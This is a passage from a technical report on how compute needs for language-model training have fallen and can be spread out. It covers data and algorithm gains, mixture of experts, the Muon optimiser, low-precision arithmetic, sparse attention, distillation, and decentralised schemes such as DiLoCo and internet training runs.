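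Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They collected one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed for a given capability by 12×, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by only 3.7×. Changing both together reduced it by 15× over the six years, or about 1.57× a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so this experiment has the same kind of shortfall as Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

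The two studies are compatible. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so they miss the largest algorithmic change. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a single collection of text, so their results can't reflect improvements in training data. Benchmark scores, however, depend on how closely the training text resembles the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on a collection called the Pile gave much worse scores than training on the collection that preceded it. They suspect that the Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

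The gain from better data may shrink in larger runs. Poor text harms small models more than large ones because small models have less capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han therefore warn against applying their 12× figure to frontier models. They also did not test synthetic data or expert-written material, both of which could help frontier models more than filtering does.

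Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter. Recent progress is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms, because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. It is easier to explain by better data and by the growth of reinforcement learning, which relies on new kinds of training task.

Steven Byrnes offers a rough check on these estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5×, better algorithms for 5× and better data for 8×. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, by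 a combined 40× in seven years. That is about 1.7× a year, close to what Patel and Han measured at a similar scale.

Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents the split only as plausible. But it helps to explain why some estimates are much higher. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work to keep newer and more numerous chips busy. If so, multiplying it by the growth in compute would count some of the same progress twice.

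### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match an existing model, which is easier than building the first of its kind. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, can choose data to suit the same tests and may be able to train on the existing model's outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fiftyfold reduction in compute relative to Grok 4 in nine months is a rate of nearly 200× a year, not counting post-training. On Ho's more cautious range, matching Grok 4 a year after its release would take between 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

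A developer who uses Grok 4's full compute budget on the more efficient method won't necessarily get a far better model. The concept of effective compute implies that they will, but Epoch AI points out that this doesn't hold for distillation. If the best available teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a student can come close to it with much less, but training the student with 10²⁵ FLOP as well won't take it far beyond the teacher.

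Efficiency has therefore mattered less at the frontier than below it. Over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5, while the compute used for the best model grew about 500-fold, even on Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5. Better methods can also advance the frontier, as they did with GPT-5, but that took a new kind of post-training, not just a more efficient version of existing training.

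In a model of AI research, Tadepalli distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, from gains in capability, which extend the range of work it can do. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Similarly, a laboratory that can train last year's best model ten times for what one training run used to cost may still be unable to train a better one.

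## Which training techniques save compute today, and by how much?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the pre-training compute, and its design combines most of the techniques that developers now use to make training more efficient. All of them keep backpropagation. Some reduce the number of operations, while others make each operation faster or reduce the memory a model needs. The table summarises the design that *DeepSeek-V4* describes.

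| Technique | How DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses it | What it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses 6 of a layer's 384 experts, plus one that is always active | FLOP |
| Muon optimiser | Updates most of the weights | FLOP, by learning more from each token |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 8-bit training; 4-bit expert weights for generating text | Time and memory |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to selected or compressed parts of the earlier text | FLOP on long texts |
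| Distillation | Merges more than ten specialist models into one | FLOP, if a good teacher exists |

### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each layer contains attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this one network with many, called experts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe what happens to each token:

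1. A small router, which learns along with the rest of the model, scores all the experts.
2. The training program sends the token to the K experts with the highest scores, which may be on different chips.
3. Each of these experts computes an output, and the layer adds the outputs together, giving more weight to some than to others.

The output is Σ pₑfₑ(x), where x is the token's list of numbers, fₑ is an expert, pₑ is its weight, and the sum covers only the K chosen experts.

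In V4-Pro, each expert has three 7,168-by-3,072 matrices, or 66 million weights. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer, or 28 billion weights across all layers. The other 21 billion active parameters are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Ling models, measured how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves compared with a dense model that reaches the same loss. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The saving grew with the compute budget and as models used a smaller share of their experts. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts, their formula predicted a saving of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. They tested this by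 training a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text with seven times as much compute. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports the same saving for the Ling 2.0 family, after checking one of its smaller models.

Other estimates are lower. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on Ling, found an average saving of about 3× in runs of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues put the saving at about 2.5× for DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model, and Gundlach and colleagues used 2× in their reconstruction of past progress. Differences in model design and run size probably explain some of the gap. DeepSeekMoE activates 17.5% of its parameters, compared with under 5% for Ant Group's test model, and the smaller runs would be expected to save less. The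 saving disappears at very small scale. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), dense models performed better at 10 and 20 million active parameters when trained on the usual amount of text, and mixture-of-experts models did better only with 5 to 20 times as much.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory because the chips have to hold every expert. Ant Group's test model has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it outperformed.

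Using a mixture of experts also cuts training time by less than it cuts FLOP. Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that their early training software slowed down as they added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed. Storing weights, combining gradients and updating the weights all take longer as the total parameter count grows. The chips also have to send tokens to their experts and back. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in a design like DeepSeek-V3's unless engineers optimise it. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. With those shares, a model that needs a seventh of the FLOP would train at most five times as fast.

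Engineers can recover much of the lost speed. Tao and colleagues used their new software to train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 B300s, and each chip performed 858 trillion useful FLOP per second. That is 38% of the chip's 16-bit peak, although the software used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work.

Fast links between chips are essential. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's chips can exchange data without delaying the computation if they have one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. An H100 at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 gigabytes per second, which NVLink can supply but a standard PCIe connection cannot.

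Routing can also make training unstable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights helped, but it added about 20% to training time while in use, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump.

### Muon

Backpropagation computes the gradients, and a separate procedure, the optimiser, sets how far each weight moves. Most developers have used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. Muon, another optimiser, calculates the update for a whole matrix of weights at once.

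*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) explains that Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M. This matrix can always be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each direction. Muon orthogonalises the update by replacing M with UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. If M has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a plain update would change the weights a hundred times as much in the first direction, while Muon changes them equally in both. The model can then learn from patterns that show up only weakly in the gradient.

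Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeating

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M,

which requires only matrix multiplication and addition. DeepSeek first shrinks M so that no strength exceeds 1, then runs eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A strength of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09 in the first four rounds, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. Two more rounds, with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, bring it almost exactly to 1.

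Muon does this extra work once per step, so it adds proportionally less compute when batches are larger. For one of V4-Pro's expert matrices, the ten rounds take about 150,000 FLOP per weight. DeepSeek's largest batches contain 94 million tokens, and each expert processes about 1.5 million of them. The forward and backward passes then take about 9 million FLOP per weight, so Muon adds less than 2%. With batches of four million tokens, it would add 40% to the work on these matrices.

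#### How much Muon saves

In early reports, the Muon optimizer needed about half as much training compute as AdamW. *Muon* (2025), for example, found that the optimizer reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, and that this advantage grew slightly with model size.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt such figures. Many studies had compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally carefully, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest optimisers, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. Measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss, they were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only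 about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW for models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters.

Muon may have a greater advantage in large runs because it works better than AdamW with large batches. Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, tested mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. As they increased the batch size to as much as 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse while Muon's held up. Larger batches let a developer divide each training step among more chips, so training can finish sooner even if it takes nearly as many FLOP.

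On small models, Muon can be slower than AdamW even when it needs less data. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimisers on one accelerator. Muon reached a lower loss from the same data in all 20 paired tests. With equal training time, however, AdamW did better on language, because a basic version of Muon spent over half the training time on its updates. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%.

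Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW gives better results than Muon after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) once a model has seen enough text in pre-training. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Developers now train on a great deal of text per parameter, so Muon's lower pre-training loss may overstate its benefit to the finished model.

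Muon saves memory because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two, and it runs on any accelerator. But it has to process each matrix whole, which makes it harder to divide the work among chips.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can multiply numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits. When *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares how much compute different models use, it counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Using fewer bits saves time, electricity and memory, but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

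A number stored in a few bits can take only a few values. The usual 4-bit format, FP4, has just 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To make these values usable, small groups of numbers share a scale factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, each group has 16 numbers, and the whole table of numbers has a further scale factor. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, dividing the group by a scale factor of 0.005 turns that number into 6. A weight of 0.012 in the same group becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and so represents 0.010.

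During training, most weight updates are far smaller than the gap between neighboring rounded values, so rounding would erase them. Training programs therefore keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, apply the updates to that copy, and round it only for the multiplications. Tao and colleagues do this in their 8-bit training.

Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication makes training less than twice as fast, because the chip also does other work. If multiplication takes 70% of the time, as in Llama 3 405B, 8-bit arithmetic that fully doubled its speed would make training about 1.5 times as fast. If multiplication takes 50% of the time, slightly more than in DeepSeek-V3, training would be about 1.3 times as fast. Moving fewer bytes could add to these gains.

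DeepSeek used FP8, an 8-bit format, for much of V3's training in 2024. Four-bit training is newer. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model using NVFP4, a 4-bit format, on 10 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The losses stayed close, with a small gap near the end, and the models scored about equally well on tests. Using higher precision for a small part of training narrowed the gap in loss.

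This is strong evidence for models of that size, but V4-Pro's pre-training took 13 times as much compute. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several NVFP4 training methods and also leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. The speedup requires chips with 4-bit matrix units. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, have them, but the H100 doesn't support precisions below 8 bits.

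DeepSeek-V4 instead uses FP4 to save memory and time when the model generates text. During post-training, DeepSeek rounds the 32-bit expert weights to FP4, converts them to FP8 without further loss and does the multiplications in FP8. The training step takes just as much arithmetic, but it trains the model to work with 4-bit weights. The chips can then load real 4-bit weights when the model generates text, both for users and for its attempts during reinforcement learning.

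BitNet, a family of models from Microsoft, takes this much further and greatly reduces the hardware needed to run a finished model. Its later versions are ternary, meaning that each weight in the main matrices is −1, 0 or 1. Storing 70 billion such weights takes about 14 gigabytes instead of 140, and multiplying by them requires only addition and subtraction. BitNet doesn't reduce the hardware needed for training, because the training program still keeps high-precision weights, rounds them for each forward pass and applies the gradients to the unrounded copy.

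### Sparse attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of them. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the stored information for every 4 tokens into one entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro.
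- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At the end of a million-token text, a token would attend to about 1,150 entries in the first kind of layer and 7,900 in the second, instead of a million. The indexer still has to score 250,000 compressed entries, but it does so in 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little compute.

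At that length, V4-Pro uses 27% as many FLOP to generate a token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention, so the saving over ordinary attention would be larger.

Sparse attention saves more training compute on longer texts. By Austin and colleagues' rule, in a model as wide as V4-Pro, ordinary attention's comparisons between tokens would take as much computation as everything else at about 57,000 tokens. Removing all of those comparisons would save about 7% of the FLOP at 4,000 tokens, half at 64,000 and 95% at a million. DeepSeek accordingly began pre-training V4 with ordinary attention on texts of 4,000 tokens, and introduced sparse attention when the texts reached 64,000. It trained V4.1-Flash, released later in 2026, with sparse attention on texts of 64,000 tokens from the start. Sparse attention works on ordinary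 accelerators but needs specially written routines.

V4.1-Flash also gives some idea of what better design and data can achieve together. It has 16 billion active parameters when generating text and was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Counting all 16 billion, this comes to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek reports that the two models were comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training, and attributes this partly to better data. Savings from different techniques often overlap, so multiplying the best figures for each would probably overstate the combined saving.

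### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the single next token a model learns from in pre-training. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 30%, the student learns that both are plausible, even when the text says "cat".

DeepSeek used distillation to merge V4's specialist models into one. The final model wrote its own answers, and the training program compared its probabilities with those of the relevant specialist at each token. The measure of disagreement was

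Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token)),

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, to which the student gives 60% and 40% and the teacher 90% and 10%. The disagreement is then about 0.31, and it falls to zero when the probabilities match.

This method uses more compute per token than pre-training. For each token, writing an answer takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, running a teacher of the same size over it takes another 2, and the student's forward and backward passes take the same 6 as in pre-training, for a total of 10. Distillation saves compute only if the student needs far fewer tokens than it would otherwise, or is much smaller than the teacher.

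Distillation can save a great deal of compute when a suitable trained model already exists, as BERT did for DistilBERT. This helps a developer who wants several cheap models from one expensive one, or who can learn from another company's model. It does not reduce the compute needed to train the first model at a new level of capability. DeepSeek likewise had to train its specialist models with reinforcement learning before the final model could copy their skills.

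### Training a large model on one GPU

Some methods let a developer train a very large model on a single GPU, but they save GPU memory rather than compute. Training with AdamW takes at least 12 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, so a model with 120 billion parameters needs 1.44 terabytes, about ten times the memory of Nvidia's H200.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of this in the host computer's much cheaper memory. It copies one layer's weights to the GPU, computes with them and discards them while the next layer's weights are arriving. In the backward pass, it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them all, and sends each layer's gradients back to the host, where the CPU updates the weights. With 1.5 terabytes of host memory, one H200 could train a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters. The largest dense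 model had 72 billion.

MegaTrain keeps the GPU fairly busy. On a GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU similar to the H100, it sustained 264 trillion FLOP per second with a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.84 times as fast as an established method that also uses host memory. At that speed, fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about nine hours. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, MegaTrain matched the accuracy of standard methods.

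MegaTrain does not reduce the arithmetic needed for pre-training, and even adds some by recomputing results. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100-class chip would need about 48 years at 40% utilisation, or over 70 years at MegaTrain's measured speed. A trillion tokens is also only 10 per parameter, half the ratio recommended in the Chinchilla paper.

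Consumer GPUs have the same limits. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software for fine-tuning models on a server with eight RTX 4090s, graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The software also keeps the weights in host memory and gives each group of layers to the next GPU in turn, so no GPU has to wait for another with a heavier share. For models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as with the best existing methods on the same hardware. The server could even adapt a 235-billion-parameter model using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

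Such methods can make fine-tuning affordable for a small company or a university, but pre-training on the same equipment would still take far too long. On a single RTX 3090, MegaTrain processed 341 tokens per second with a 14-billion-parameter model. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take 93 years.

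## Can training be spread over distant or weaker machines?

A single consumer GPU would take decades to pre-train a useful model, but millions of these GPUs exist, and large companies own accelerators at many sites. Combining them is hard because the chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange results at every step.

Chips that split one copy of the model between them need the fastest links, because they exchange partial results throughout each training step. Developers also give each group of chips its own full copy and a share of the batch, then average the gradients from all groups before updating any weights, so the copies stay identical.

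Suppose two distant sites together train a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the gradients fill 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and take 160 seconds to cross a link of 1 gigabit per second. With about 60 H100s, each site could process four million tokens in 10 seconds, so the chips would be idle 94% of the time. NVLink would carry the same gradients in about 0.02 seconds, which is why developers put the chips in one building.

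Home connections are even slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take 5,000 years. But if the two sites in the example exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 160, adding about 3% to the computing time.

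### Many local steps, one shared update

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, worked out how to train this way without losing much quality. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication". Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for several hundred steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
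3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the starting weights, and every site receives the result.

If a weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the average decrease is 0.07, so plain averaging would set it to 0.93. DiLoCo's second optimiser uses momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. This worked much better than plain averaging.

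Each site is still a cluster with fast links inside it. DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between sites.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters and eight workers. They measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is lower for better models. The three runs below used the same amount of compute and data:

| Method | Exchanges between workers | Relative training time | Perplexity |
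|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a batch eight times as large | 64,000 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | 128 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker taking eight times as many steps | 0 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary training that took the same time, but a worse one than ordinary training that took longer. The model was slightly worse when the machines exchanged updates less often, with perplexity 2.9% higher when they did so every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

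These models were tiny, so the obvious worry was that the method would fail on larger ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found the opposite. They trained models of different sizes with an exchange every 30 steps and compared their losses with those from ordinary training:

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
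|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

The penalty shrank as models grew, and with two copies it became a small gain. With four copies, however, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, also beat ordinary training at every size, so the gain seems to come mostly from the second optimiser rather than from distributing the training. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was about 0.5% higher with four copies than with one.

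Small differences in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so matching the single-copy model would take about 1.5 times as many FLOP. Extending the same trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of 6. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116), where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. With 20 tokens per parameter, it implies factors of about 1.6 for eight copies and 9 for 10,000. Nobody has tested anything like 10,000 copies, so the factors of 6 and 9 only suggest that the extra compute could be large.

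### Training across a company's own data centres

The original DiLoCo leaves the link between sites unused for most of each round, then sends all its updates at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the weights into fragments and exchanges each fragment at a different step, while the chips keep computing. This version also sends each number in 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that it needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

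All the sites still had to keep pace with one another, so one broken chip could hold up the whole run. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this constraint. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program running on CPUs. The program can update a fragment after receiving it from only one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down rejoins later with up-to-date weights.

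When the team combined two generations of TPU in one run, updating without the brief wait cut the average score on vision tests from 38% to 26%. With the wait, the score was 37% and the learners were never idle.

The team also simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year, the cluster has a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips did useful work 88% of the time. With ordinary training, the figure was 58% if training could continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it couldn't. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, scored about as well on tests as one trained in the ordinary way.

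*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but the scale is still modest. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

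Large companies are interested in spreading training over distant sites mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google has since introduced a network called Virgo for workloads that need more space and power than one data centre has, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for the same purpose. Faster networks reduce the need for DiLoCo, but they can't remove the delay caused by distance.

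Communication will eventually limit training even within one site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data starts to limit training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forty times the total used to train Grok 4, unless developers can make batches much larger. DiLoCo may help with this too, since Charles and colleagues found that it tolerates larger batches than ordinary training.

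### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that connect their own clusters from communities that pool their machines over the internet. The communities have much less hardware. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was an early milestone. It was trained on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The machines computed for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 8 minutes.

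The largest well-documented run since then produced Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did so during the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each update. The table applies the rule of six operations to the main internet runs and to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

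| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, but scored about four percentage points lower on two common-sense tests. Better training text may explain part of its success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark judged Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

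Covenant's participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The participant kept whatever it had not sent and added it to later updates. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

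These figures suggest that the connections were much faster than a household's. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes, and every participant had to download about 16 of them. Downloading them in 70 seconds requires about 3.6 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second, but at that speed the downloads would take more than eight minutes. The limit may have applied to each GPU, or it may have been 500 megabytes per second.

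Other developers claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over links of 1 gigabit per second, and promised to train it again in public and release the weights. Macrocosmos has announced Orion-100B, a run at the 100-billion-parameter scale. Parameter counts alone don't establish which run used the most compute, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. For example, a 107-billion-parameter model trained on only 10 billion tokens would have used about a seventieth of Covenant's compute.

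At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, and Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Compute for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. To stay on the trend from Consilience, a run in late 2026 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on roughly 10 trillion tokens.

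Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because machines can generate attempts without exchanging gradients. They download the current weights, write their attempts and send back text. They can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so much of the communication happens while they work. In the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, the scattered machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

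### What limits internet training

Most people can't take part because their machines have too little memory. DiLoCo requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model, and for 72 billion parameters the weights, gradients and AdamW's running averages take at least 864 gigabytes. Covenant therefore asked each participant for at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. *Orion-100B* puts the cost at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can join on those terms. Host memory could hold some of this data, but training would be slower.

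The alternative is to give each machine only a few layers. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The machines have to pass intermediate results to one another within every step, which is difficult over the internet. Doubling the width of a model doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the arithmetic, so communication is less of a burden in larger models. Pluralis had also developed a way to compress the intermediate results up to 100-fold. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 19 H100s could have done in the same time at 40% utilisation.

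Strangers may also send faulty or dishonest updates. Covenant's validation program applied a sample of the updates to the model and checked whether each one lowered the loss. It penalised participants whose updates lowered the loss more on random text than on their assigned text, a sign that they had copied someone else's update. It also scaled updates to a similar size so that no participant could dominate. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the program accepted 17. These checks catch laziness and sabotage better than subtle manipulation, because an update that lowered the loss while adding a hidden behaviour could pass.

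Even with perfect software, internet projects would need far more chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could complete a training run similar in size to GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 100 days. The same network would need six and a half years to repeat Grok 4's training. People will build more when they can earn money from it, as they have with Bitcoin. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which Epoch AI thinks would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

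Spreading out a training run doesn't save electricity either, because the chips still have to do all the arithmetic. Split across eight sites, Grok 4's training would still take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7.5 × 10²⁶ if the 1.5-fold penalty applied to a model that large. A developer using DiLoCo could train without a single giant cluster and its fast links, but would need at least as many chip-hours.

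## Can language models be trained without backpropagation, and would that end the need for GPUs?

Even distributed training uses backpropagation at every site, but some researchers want to replace it. Their methods can already fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, sometimes better than standard reinforcement learning does. Training a model from scratch is much harder. The best-known attempt used thousands of times as many operations as backpropagation needs for the same text, and produced a model far too weak to be useful.

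### What backpropagation demands of a chip

Backpropagation uses a lot of memory to store intermediate results. It also has to work back through the layers in order. Spyra points out in *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) that this limits how much of the work the hardware can do at once.

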